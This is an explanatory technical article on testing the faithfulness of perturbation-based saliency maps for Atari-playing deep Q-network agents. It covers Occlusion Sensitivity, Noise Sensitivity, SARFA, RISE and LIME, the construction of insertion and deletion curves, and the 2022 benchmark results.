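# Testing whether saliency maps are faithful to Atari-playing reinforcement learning agents

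## What does a saliency map of an Atari agent claim, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to the network's output. High scores usually appear as bright colour laid over the picture. Computer-vision researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, and others soon applied it to agents that learn to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most of that work uses Atari 2600 games. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 32 works that draw saliency maps for agents. Ten of them use perturbation saliency, which alters parts of the screen and records how the output changes.

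People use saliency maps to draw conclusions about what an agent has learned. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) mapped an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time. As the ball came towards the agent's paddle, the bright region covered the paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a deterministic opponent, and that it had overfitted to that opponent. Nobody could have learned this from watching the agent play. But the inference fails if the map is wrong and the network did use the ball in that frame.

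### The agent and its outputs

The agent usually tested is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An Atari frame has 210×160 pixels in 128 colours. A preprocessing step turns it grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84×84, then stacks the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The network receives these 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers and, in a single pass, returns one number for each available action. The first seven games had between 4 and 18 actions.

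Each of these outputs is a Q-value, the network's estimate of future reward if the agent takes the corresponding action now and follows its policy afterwards. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A fully trained DQN's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the larger 2015 version of the network as having three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units and a linear output layer. Experiments discussed later overwrite these layers one by one.

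A map of a DQN has one score per screen position, so 7,056 scores for 28,224 inputs. The methods below treat the four frames as four channels of one image and alter a position in all of them together. Such a map cannot distinguish a network that used the ball's present position from one that used where the ball was three frames ago. (Greydanus and colleagues had a different set-up, a recurrent network with a memory, and altered only the current frame.)

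A Q-value also combines a state value and an advantage. The state value is how good the current situation is for the agent, whichever action it takes, and the advantage is how much better or worse one action is than the rest. Q-values of (5, 4, 3) and (105, 104, 103) lead to the same action by the same margin, but the second situation is far more promising. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with a separate stream for each quantity and made a saliency map for each on the driving game Enduro. The two maps were quite different, though neither was wrong. The state-value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and also the score. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road and lit up when a car was directly in front.

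In theory the advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value. For an agent that always takes the best action, though, the state value equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is always zero and there is nothing to track. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean instead:

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (mean of q(I, ·) over all actions)

This shifts the numbers from their textbook meaning by a constant but doesn't change the ranking of the actions. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) uses the same formula, and uses the Q-value of the analysed action as the state value. Using the Q-value this way is more a convention than a clean separation of state value from advantage, because that Q-value is the mean plus the advantage.

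### Faithfulness, and why nobody can look up the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network used. Some researchers, including Huber and colleagues, call it fidelity. Researchers usually contrast it with plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to humans. That paper is about language models, but it treats heat-maps in general as claims about which parts of an input were more relevant than others to a decision, so a convincing map can still be false.

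A faithful saliency map can easily look wrong to a person. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier labels the photograph "car" because of the road, a faithful map highlights the road, and a human judge who has drawn a box around the car marks the map wrong. An Atari agent might also rely on the score display or another part of the screen that no player would look at.

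A saliency map can help people without being faithful to the agent. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave forty chess players puzzles with and without saliency maps of a chess engine's move. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles with no map, 72.41% with maps from their method, SARFA, and 40.84% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues. This is good evidence that SARFA maps help with chess puzzles. But a player succeeds by finding what matters on the board, which may not be what drove the engine's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though every explanation would be false.

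The obvious way to check a saliency map is to compare it with the correct one. Researchers can approximate this for classifiers by planting an artificial feature that a model must use to classify a dataset perfectly, then checking whether the map highlights it. Huber and colleagues see two obstacles to doing this for agents. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made dataset to modify, and an agent does not identify what is in an image, so it is unclear how a planted feature should affect its long-term decisions. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to validate saliency maps on Atari and finds only substitutes for comparison with a correct map. Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in one experiment, using a feature they had inserted themselves. Another group compared its maps with human eye movements, which are evidence about humans rather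 than the agent.

Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can flow through it, which makes it possible to check an attribution against known wiring. On Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, as if the joystick did nothing, while a corrected gradient was concentrated entirely on the cannon that the joystick moves. There is now a correct answer to check attributions against for the console, but still none for a policy trained on it. Maier and colleagues say they did not study a learned agent.

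Anyone can read every weight of a DQN, but there is no uniquely correct way to turn its arithmetic into one number per pixel. Suppose the Q-value of the chosen action is 5 when the ball and paddle are both on the screen, and 2 when either or both are gone. Removing the ball, the paddle or both then lowers the Q-value by 3. One could give each object a score of 3, since each is indispensable, or 1.5, so that the scores add up to the total loss. Knowing the network's behaviour completely in this example is not enough to determine which is right. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption under which heat-maps can be faithful, which is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. That assumption fails here because removing one object changes the Q-value only if the other is present.

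That leaves indirect tests, which researchers still rely on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes how researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because they cannot observe the decision process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than as a strict yes or no. They reason that any explanation simpler than the model loses something and that a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

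### Five ways to score a pixel

Huber and colleagues later benchmarked five perturbation methods. Each method makes an altered version I′ of the screen I, runs the network on both and compares the outputs, without needing access to the weights. The methods differ in the fill, which is whatever replaces a removed pixel, and in how they turn the change in output into a score S(λ) for a pixel λ. Below, q(I) without an action stands for the Q-value of the action under analysis, normally the one the agent chose.

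Occlusion Sensitivity is the oldest and plainest. It goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square over photographs and watched a classifier's output. For an agent, a square patch of black or grey moves across the screen, and the pixels under it receive

S(λ) = q(I) − q(I′)

Huber and colleagues write this as 1 − q(I′). The two versions differ by the same constant for every pixel, so they rank the pixels identically.

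Noise Sensitivity is the method of Greydanus and colleagues. Their worry about a plain patch was that it adds edges and colour of its own; a grey square might make a classifier more confident that it has an elephant in front of it. They therefore blur a small region, which for the ball in Pong amounts to making its position uncertain. (Despite the name there is no random noise.) The score is half the squared distance between the output vectors before and after:

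S(λ) = ½ · Σₐ (q(I, a) − q(I′, a))²

The sum runs over all actions, which will matter when the network's weights are randomized. The original formula did not contain Q-values. Greydanus and colleagues worked with actor-critic agents, which have separate outputs for the policy and the state value, and they drew a map for each. A DQN does not have separate outputs for these, so putting its Q-values into the policy formula merges the two maps.

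RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once. It draws N coarse random grids in which each cell is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the screen, and multiplies the screen by each resulting mask Mᵢ, so that masked areas go dark. Then

S(λ) = (1 / (p·N)) · Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In words, a pixel's score is the average output over those masks that left it visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this reading is exact only if one ignores the enlargement step, which produces half-covered pixels. An irrelevant pixel does not score zero under RISE; it scores the average output over all masks. In the ball-and-paddle case with p = ½, ball and paddle each get 3.5 and an empty patch of background gets 2.75, so only comparisons within a map mean anything.

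LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cuts the screen into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It deletes random combinations of them and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from which superpixels survived. The fit picks weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (q(z) − w·z′)²

Here z is an altered screen, z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels it kept, and π(z) gives more influence to screens that resemble the original. Every pixel in a superpixel then gets that superpixel's weight as its score. In the ball-and-paddle case, a fit with a constant term and equal influence for all four screens gives each object a score of 1.5, while Occlusion Sensitivity gives each a score of 3. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no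 faithful linear explanation.

SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, is Puri and colleagues' answer to a complaint about the earlier methods. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen makes every move worse by about the same amount. Methods that look at raw changes in value mark the queen as important, although it has no part in the tactic behind the move. SARFA therefore begins with a softmax, which turns the Q-values into shares that sum to 1. For the analysed action â:

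P(I, â) = exp q(I, â) / Σₐ exp q(I, a)

Δp = P(I, â) − P(I′, â)

An equal drop in all Q-values leaves the shares as they were, so Δp is zero. A second term penalises changes that mostly reshuffle the other actions. It takes the softmax over every action except â, before and after the perturbation, and measures the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions coincide. The score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

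K = 1 / (1 + KL)

S(λ) = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

SARFA does not fix a perturbation. Puri and colleagues used blur on Atari and removed pieces in chess.

### Three perturbations, scored three ways

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values 5, 4 and 3, so it chooses the first. Perturbations A, B and C each alter a different part of the screen. A lowers every Q-value by 1. B changes the first two Q-values to 4.5 each. C lowers only the third, from 3 to 1.

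| Perturbation | Q-values afterwards | Occlusion Sensitivity | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA | Advantage of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4, 3) | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| A | (4, 3, 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | (4.5, 4.5, 3) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | (5, 4, 1) | 0 | 2.0 | −0.12 | 1.67 |

Occlusion Sensitivity and Noise Sensitivity both put A above B, and SARFA puts B above A. The reversal comes entirely from the uniform shift. Under A the agent expects less reward but prefers the first action exactly as much as before, and SARFA ignores that by design. Under B the preference disappears. The first action's share falls from 0.665 to 0.450, so Δp is 0.215; the other two actions' shares of the remainder move only a little, K is 0.98, and the harmonic mean comes to 0.35. (Huber and colleagues write the KL term in the opposite direction from Puri and colleagues. To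 two decimals it makes no difference here.)

C is the awkward case. Occlusion Sensitivity scores it zero because the chosen action's Q-value does not change. Noise Sensitivity gives it the highest score in the table because the Q-value of another action changes, even though the agent was not going to take that action. SARFA gives it a slightly negative score because lowering the third action's Q-value raises the first action's share from 0.665 to 0.721. Puri and colleagues state that scores lie between 0 and 1, so anyone implementing the formula has to decide how to handle negative scores.

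Each score in the Noise Sensitivity column splits exactly into a part due to the change in the mean Q-value and a part due to changes in the advantages. A's 1.5 comes entirely from the mean, B's 0.25 comes entirely from the advantages, and C's 2.0 is 0.67 from the mean and 1.33 from the advantages. A bright spot on a Noise Sensitivity map of a DQN could therefore reflect a change in the mean, the advantages, or both, and the map doesn't show which.

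SARFA depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all the Q-values by ten doesn't change how the agent acts, but it raises B's score from 0.35 to 0.67. Occlusion Sensitivity scores would grow tenfold and keep their order.

RISE and LIME have no column because they build each score from many altered screens. Both use the chosen action's Q-value, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, so a region that behaves like A can score highly under either. Anyone testing these maps must also choose which output to measure. A's pixels matter most if the test measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, but if it measures the drop in that action's advantage, they don't matter at all and B's pixels rank first.

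## How is an insertion or deletion curve computed for an agent?

A saliency map ranks the pixels of a screen, and the obvious way to test a ranking is to act on it. Remove the pixels that the map puts first, and the network's output should change more than if other pixels had gone. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave this idea a general form for colour photographs. They overwrote the highest-scored 9×9 patch with random noise, then the next, and recorded the classifier's output f after each step. Their measure is the average drop over L steps, which they then averaged over 5,040 images:

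AOPC = (1 / (L+1)) · Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ), for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k patches have gone. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image.

Petsiuk and colleagues continued the removal until every pixel had been removed, and added a reverse test called insertion. Their deletion curve starts from the real image and removes pixels, highest-scored first, so a good map gives a steep fall and a small area under the curve (AUC). Their insertion curve starts from a fully altered image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a steep rise and a large AUC. Both curves plot a probability against the fraction of pixels removed or restored, so both areas lie between 0 and 1. On ImageNet photographs with one standard classifier, the four methods they compared scored 0.66 to 0.73 for insertion and 0.11 to 0.14 for deletion. Q-values have no such bounds,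 which causes most of the difficulty in applying these curves to agents.

### The procedure

Huber and colleagues compute an insertion curve for one state and one map as follows.

1. Fix the action to explain, normally the one the agent chooses on the real screen.
2. Sort the 7,056 screen positions from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Cover the whole screen with the fill, query the network and note its output for the fixed action.
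4. Restore the 84 highest-scored positions to their real values and query the network again.
5. Restore the next 84, and continue until the real screen is back. This takes 84 steps and gives 85 outputs.
6. Plot the outputs against the fraction of the screen restored and take the area under the curve.

The action from step 1 stays fixed throughout, even if the agent would choose another one on a half-restored screen. A deletion curve is computed the same way, except that the process starts from the real screen and fills 84 positions at a time, again highest-scored first.

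Joining the points with straight lines makes the area a sum of trapezoids. For outputs y₀ to yₙ at equal spacing:

AUC = (1/n) · ( y₀/2 + y₁ + … + yₙ₋₁ + yₙ/2 )

On a curve with five points, one map might give outputs of 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an area of (0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. Another might give 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, for an area of 0.375. The curves for any two maps of the same state start from the same filled screen and end at the same real screen, so both of these start at 0 and end at 1, and only the points in between depend on the map.

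The area under the curve depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the ball a score of 100 and the paddle 1 gets the same area as one that gives them 2 and 1. This makes it easier to compare RISE, which gives irrelevant pixels nonzero scores, with methods that give them zero. It also means that the curve can't test whether the map's brightness is proportional to any quantity.

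### Which output to track

Because a Q-value combines state value and advantage, Huber and colleagues draw two kinds of curve. They plot the fixed action's Q-value to test whether a saliency map highlights what matters to the state value, and that action's advantage to test whether the map highlights what matters to the choice of action.

The two can favour opposite maps. Suppose a filled Pac-Man screen gives three actions Q-values of (2, 2, 2). Restoring the score display adds 2 to all of them, and restoring a ghost adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the third. The real screen then gives (5, 4, 3), and the agent takes the first action.

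| Order of restoration | Q-value of first action | Area | Advantage of first action | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display, then ghost | 2, 4, 5 | 3.75 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| Ghost, then score display | 2, 3, 5 | 3.25 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

A map that ranks the score display first does better when the curve measures the Q-value, while a map that ranks the ghost first does better when it measures the advantage. Each map could be faithful to the quantity on which it does better. The two quantities don't fully separate the features, though, because the ghost also raises the Q-value curve.

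In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested several agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method whose network gives each action a probability, and tracked the probability of the chosen action. The area under the curve then stays between 0 and 1, and the probability, like the advantage, doesn't change when all actions look better by the same amount. But once the agent is almost certain, the probability is close to 1, and further evidence for the action barely raises it. Using this measure with a DQN would require converting its Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and the result would then depend on the units of reward, as SARFA scores do.

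### The fill

Petsiuk and colleagues began the insertion curve with a heavily blurred photograph, because a classifier can mistake an oval region restored onto a plain canvas for a balloon. For the deletion curve, they set pixels to a constant instead, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Huber and colleagues computed every insertion curve twice, once with a black fill and once with uniform random noise, because earlier tests on image classifiers had shown that the choice of fill strongly affects the result. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so covering an object with black roughly deletes it. Random noise had done well in the earlier tests.

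It is easy to see why the fills might disagree. Where the background of a game is already black, restoring a background pixel to a black screen changes nothing, so a map that ranks background early merely wastes steps. On a noisy screen, restoring the same pixel removes a speck of noise, and if noise disturbs the network, that alone can move the output. Background pixels can therefore earn credit under one fill and not under the other. (Neither fill gives screens that occur in play, which is a separate objection to the whole procedure.)

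The choice of fill can affect both scores, as Zuo and colleagues found when they varied how the masked-out part of the screen was filled while training a network to produce masks, rather than while computing the curves. On Super Mario Bros, the game's background colour gave a better insertion score than black (67.5% against 51.7%), but black gave a better deletion score (16.8% against 20.4%, where lower is better). Because the fill changed the maps themselves, these figures don't isolate its effect on the curve.

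### Step size and ties

Restoring 84 positions at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, takes 85 passes through the network per curve, compared with 7,057 for restoring them one at a time. However, the order of positions within a batch then has no effect on the curve, and a small object such as a ball can reappear whole in a single step.

That loss is probably minor, because short delays barely change the area. If an object adds 1 to the output whenever it appears, regardless of what else is visible, restoring it one step later reduces the area by 1/84, or about 0.012. Restoring it halfway through reduces the area by 0.5. The area therefore differs substantially between maps that find the object early and maps that miss it, but very little between maps that rank it first and maps that rank it fifth. This may not hold for objects that affect the output only in combination.

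LIME needs a rule for ordering pixels because it gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. Huber and colleagues sort the superpixels by score and shuffle the pixels inside each one. A superpixel of 500 positions then takes about six steps to restore, and for most of that time the input shows only scattered pixels where the object should be. If the network needs the whole shape to recognise the object, the curve rises late even though LIME picked the right region. The shuffling also adds a little randomness to LIME's curves that is unrelated to the explanation.

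### The random baseline

An area of 3.75 is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Huber and colleagues ran the same procedure on maps with uniformly random pixel values. With these maps, the procedure restores the screen evenly. A real map should beat this baseline, but it may not. When Samek and colleagues compared three methods with a random order of patches, the gradient-based method scored below the random order on one of their three sets of photographs.

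It is tempting to skip the random maps and compare each curve with a straight line from its first point to its last. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out when this is justified. They studied models that output a number of any size, as a DQN does, rather than a probability. If every input adds its own fixed amount to the output, the average area under a random order equals the area under the line. If inputs interact, the average gap between the two, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to n, is

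(n+1)/2 · Σᵤ (1 − |u|) / (1 + |u|) · Δᵤ

The sum runs over groups u of inputs, where |u| is the number of inputs and Δᵤ is the extra output that appears only once the whole group is in place. Single inputs contribute nothing because 1 − |u| is zero for them. Larger groups lower the average relative to the line if Δᵤ is positive and raise it if Δᵤ is negative.

In the earlier ball-and-paddle case, the Q-value is 5 when both objects are visible and 2 otherwise, so the insertion curve is 2, 2, 5 whichever object comes first. With the axis running from 0 to 1, the area under this curve is 2.75, while the area under the straight line from 2 to 5 is 3.5. The difference is −0.75, which matches the formula's −1.5 after rescaling the axis. Every possible map of these two objects falls below the line, including the best one, so using the line as a pass mark would fail them all. Measured random maps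 avoid this problem because they are tested on the same network, with the same interactions.

### Why Huber and colleagues left out deletion

They felt that deletion was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. With a black fill, the first step of a deletion curve blacks out a few small patches of the real screen and records how far the Q-value falls, which is almost exactly how Occlusion Sensitivity scores a patch. A perturbation method may therefore do well partly because the test repeats the procedure that made its map.

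Insertion differs from deletion at least in its early steps, which show only the top-ranked pixels on an otherwise filled screen. But the two tests are only partly independent. Hama and colleagues show that when each input adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of the other inputs, the insertion and deletion areas are identical if measured from the straight line joining each curve's endpoints. Insertion therefore avoids deletion's overlap with occlusion maps only to the extent that pixels interact. An insertion curve with a black fill also uses the same fill as any map made by black occlusion.

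Dropping deletion is also a problem, because the two curves respond differently to different kinds of interaction. In the ball-and-paddle case, where the network needs both objects, deletion gives 5, 2, 2 and makes a correct map look excellent, while insertion gives 2, 2, 5 and makes it look poor. If either of two objects is enough on its own to keep the Q-value at 5, insertion gives 2, 5, 5 and deletion gives 5, 5, 2, so the map looks excellent under insertion and poor under deletion. A benchmark with only one curve will therefore favour either necessary pixels or sufficient ones, which are not always the same.

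Other studies have kept deletion. Zuo and colleagues report both insertion and deletion curves. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) uses deletion to measure how quickly the performance of an agent playing Breakout declines.

### Putting different states on one scale

Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man agent had Q-values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others, so the high-value states would dominate an average of the raw areas. The researchers considered two ways of rescaling each output x, where t is the output on the real screen and b is the output on the fully filled one. Dividing x by t makes every curve end at 1. Using (x − b) / (t − b) makes every curve start at 0 and end at 1.

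To decide, they made 28 variants of Occlusion Sensitivity: seven patch sizes from 4 to 10, in black or grey, with or without a softmax on the Q-values. For each variant, they computed insertion areas on 1,000 Pac-Man states with each fill and took the standard deviation of the 2,000 areas. They treated a low standard deviation as an early sign of a reliable metric. The table gives the lowest and highest standard deviations among the 28 variants.

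| Scaling | Tracking the Q-value | Tracking the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 to 10.17 | 0.84 to 1.42 |
| x / t | 1.14 to 2.06 | 1.99 to 3.78 |
| (x − b) / (t − b) | 10.33 to 48.56 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

The normalized version did worst by a wide margin. Huber and colleagues attribute this to states in which the agent assigns a higher value to the filled screen than to the real one. In those states t − b is negative, so the formula turns the curve upside down.

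Suppose the filled screen gets a Q-value of 4 and the real screen gets 2. One map's curve has Q-values of 4, 5, 4.5, 3 and 2, and a second map's has 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. The first curve is higher between the endpoints, so its raw area is larger, 3.875 against 2.625. Rescaling replaces each Q-value x with (x − 4) / (−2). The first curve becomes 0, −0.5, −0.25, 0.5, 1, with an area of 0.06. The second becomes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, with an area of 0.69, so the worse map now scores higher.

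Rescaling also exaggerates the curve when the filled and real screens get nearly equal scores. If the filled screen gets 1.99 and the real one 2, the formula divides by 0.01, and a curve that briefly reaches 3 reaches 101 after rescaling. A few such states would be enough to produce very large standard deviations.

Hama and colleagues subtract the area under the straight line instead of dividing. That area is (b + t) / 2 when the axis runs from 0 to 1. In the example, this subtracts 3 from both areas and leaves 0.875 and −0.375, so the better map still ranks higher. Subtraction does not correct for states with Q-values of 50, because the result is still in the units of the Q-value.

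Huber and colleagues settled on dividing the Q-value by t and leaving the advantage unscaled. The advantage of the agent's preferred action is never negative on the real screen, but it can be tiny when all the actions look about equally good, which probably explains why dividing by it made things worse. Dividing by a Q-value could in principle cause the same problem, and a negative t would flip the curve again, but Q-values on real screens should be mostly positive in games where the agent can only gain points.

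The standard deviation is a fairly weak criterion for this choice because it shrinks whenever the numbers shrink. Expressing every raw Q-value in units of 100 would cut it a hundredfold without changing how any two maps compare. Part of the improvement from dividing by t therefore comes only from making the numbers smaller, and the original argument about states with large Q-values is a better reason to do it. The test also covered only one game and one saliency method. It provides much stronger evidence against rescaling from 0 to 1, because the researchers can identify the mechanism in that case.

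Dividing by t fixes only the end of the curve. The start can take any value, so the area under the curve can be above 1 or below 0, and some of the agents did assign strongly negative values to fully filled screens. Each map of a state gets four scores, one for each combination of measure (scaled Q-value or unscaled advantage) and fill (black or random).

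## Which perturbation methods score best on insertion curves in the 2022 Atari benchmark?

No method did best on all four scores. When Huber and colleagues filled the screen with black, Occlusion Sensitivity had the highest Q-value score in two of four games and SARFA had the highest advantage score in three. When they filled it with random noise, most of the methods' scores were worse than those of random maps. These results depended largely on the colour of the patch that the saliency method itself used.

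### The agents

The benchmark has one DQN for each of four games: Ms. Pac-Man (shortened to Pac-Man), Frostbite, Space Invaders and Breakout. DQNs play Space Invaders and Breakout very well but play Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) gives this as a reason for choosing these games, since they provide both near-optimal and error-prone agents. The team picked the DQN because many later agents build on it. Every result comes from a single learning algorithm, and with one agent per game, we can't tell whether a second Breakout agent would give the same ranking.

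The 2022 benchmark took 1,000 states from a stream of play in each game and used seven methods to make saliency maps of every state. Four were Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, SARFA and RISE. The other three were versions of LIME, each using a different algorithm to cut the screen into superpixels (Felzenszwalb, SLIC or Quickshift).

### Tuning the methods

Every perturbation method has settings, such as patch size, which people often adjust by eye until the maps look reasonable. This favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead searched 4,918 settings by computer and ranked them by insertion score.

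They needed one number per setting, so they averaged the area under the curve over the two fills, standardized the result for the Q-value and the advantage separately, and added the two:

score = (m_Q − μ_Q) / σ_Q + (m_A − μ_A) / σ_A

Here m_Q and m_A are the setting's average areas on the Q-value and advantage curves, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those areas across settings. μ and σ seem to be computed separately for each method, because the scores of the ten Noise Sensitivity settings add up to exactly zero. A score of 2 for Occlusion Sensitivity therefore can't be compared with a score of 2 for SARFA.

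Running every setting on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so the researchers looked for ten states that could represent all of them. They compared 22 candidate sets, ten chosen at random and twelve chosen by variants of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that summarizes an agent's behaviour by picking states where the choice of action matters a lot and skipping those too similar to states already picked. For each set, they ranked 28 Occlusion Sensitivity settings and compared that ranking with the one from all 1,000 Pac-Man states.

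The best set of states came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a strict rule against similar states. Its Spearman rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value, and its Kendall correlations were 0.85 and 0.81. A Kendall correlation of 0.85 means that about 28 of the 378 pairs of settings were in the wrong order. With a lax rule, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did worse than picking states at random.

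These correlations are high, but they are the best of 22 attempts and cover one method on one game. The 28 settings were quick to compute, so they probably left out the smallest patches, which later scored best. It is not known whether the same ten states would work equally well for ranking LIME or RISE settings.

Huber and colleagues then set a limit of three seconds per map and took the best setting that met it. The limit excluded the top setting for every method.

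| Method | Best setting found | Score | Seconds | Setting used | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | black, patch 1 | 6.76 | 10.94 | black, patch 2 | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| Noise | blur, radius 2 | 3.08 | 5.79 | blur, radius 3 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| SARFA | black, radius 1 | 7.03 | 12.05 | black, radius 2 | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| RISE | 3,000 masks | 3.21 | 5.09 | 1,000 masks | 2.66 | 1.54 |
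| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 3,000 samples | 4.35 | 10.73 | 1,000 samples | 2.55 | 1.71 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 3,000 samples | 6.24 | 11.38 | 1,500 samples | 4.23 | 2.75 |
| LIME, SLIC | 3,000 samples | 3.99 | 3.13 | 2,000 samples | 3.86 | 2.08 |

The limit hurt some methods far more than others. On average, SARFA's best setting was about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of its twenty settings, while the one used in the benchmark was only 0.7 above. The limit had almost no effect on LIME with SLIC. Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA did well in the benchmark despite the limit, so their leads might have been larger without it.

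The bigger problem is that the team tuned the methods on the same kind of score that it then reported. The results show how well each method does on insertion curves after its settings were chosen for that purpose, so they aren't independent evidence that the maps are faithful. The ten tuning states also came from the same stream of Pac-Man play as the final test, though ten states in 1,000 can't have moved the averages much. The team tried ten settings for Noise Sensitivity, twenty for SARFA, forty for Occlusion Sensitivity, and more than 4,800 for RISE and LIME combined. If a longer search inflates scores, RISE and LIME benefited most, yet they mostly didn't win.

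### Run times

Computation time depends mostly on how many times the network has to run. The times for Occlusion Sensitivity are consistent with a patch that moves by its own width, which would require 7,056 runs for a single-pixel patch and 1,764 for a two-by-two patch. At those counts, each run took about 1.6 milliseconds on the team's Nvidia GeForce GTX TITAN X graphics card. RISE takes about the same time per mask. Blurring roughly doubles the time, so Noise Sensitivity with a radius of 1 took almost 23 seconds.

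LIME takes extra time to divide the screen into superpixels and fit a linear model, and this time grows with the number of superpixels. SLIC makes fairly large superpixels and never took more than 3.87 seconds. Quickshift took up to 12.50 seconds and Felzenszwalb up to 33.64.

The three-second limit therefore depends more on hardware and code than on the methods. The runs for one map are independent, so a computer can do many at once, and a faster implementation could probably use the single-pixel settings. Computing time would matter more for a bigger network. In an early draft from January 2021, Huber and colleagues also made saliency maps for a network that recognizes emotions in photographs of faces. A single map took from 18 seconds with Occlusion Sensitivity to 293 seconds with Noise Sensitivity.

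### Results with a black fill

The table gives the mean area under the insertion curve over 1,000 states. LIME's column shows the lowest and highest of its three versions.

| Black fill | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-value** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71 to 5.12 | 0.51 |
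| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02 to **1.11** | 0.56 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 5.80 to **7.48** | 2.13 |
| **Advantage** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 to **0.71** | 0.07 |

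The methods score better than random maps in 54 of 56 comparisons, counting LIME's versions separately. The exceptions are SARFA on the Q-value and Occlusion Sensitivity on the advantage, both in Breakout.

SARFA leads by a wide margin on the advantage in three games but is mediocre on the Q-value. One would expect this, because its formula assigns no saliency to equal changes in all the Q-values.

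Every scaled Q-value curve ends at 1, which represents the network's estimate for the full screen. Occlusion Sensitivity's area of 3.08 therefore means that the estimate averaged about three times that value while the screen was still incomplete. In Frostbite, it averaged more than five times that value. The winning maps helped the network recover its estimate early, but they also produced partial screens with much higher estimated Q-values than the full screen.

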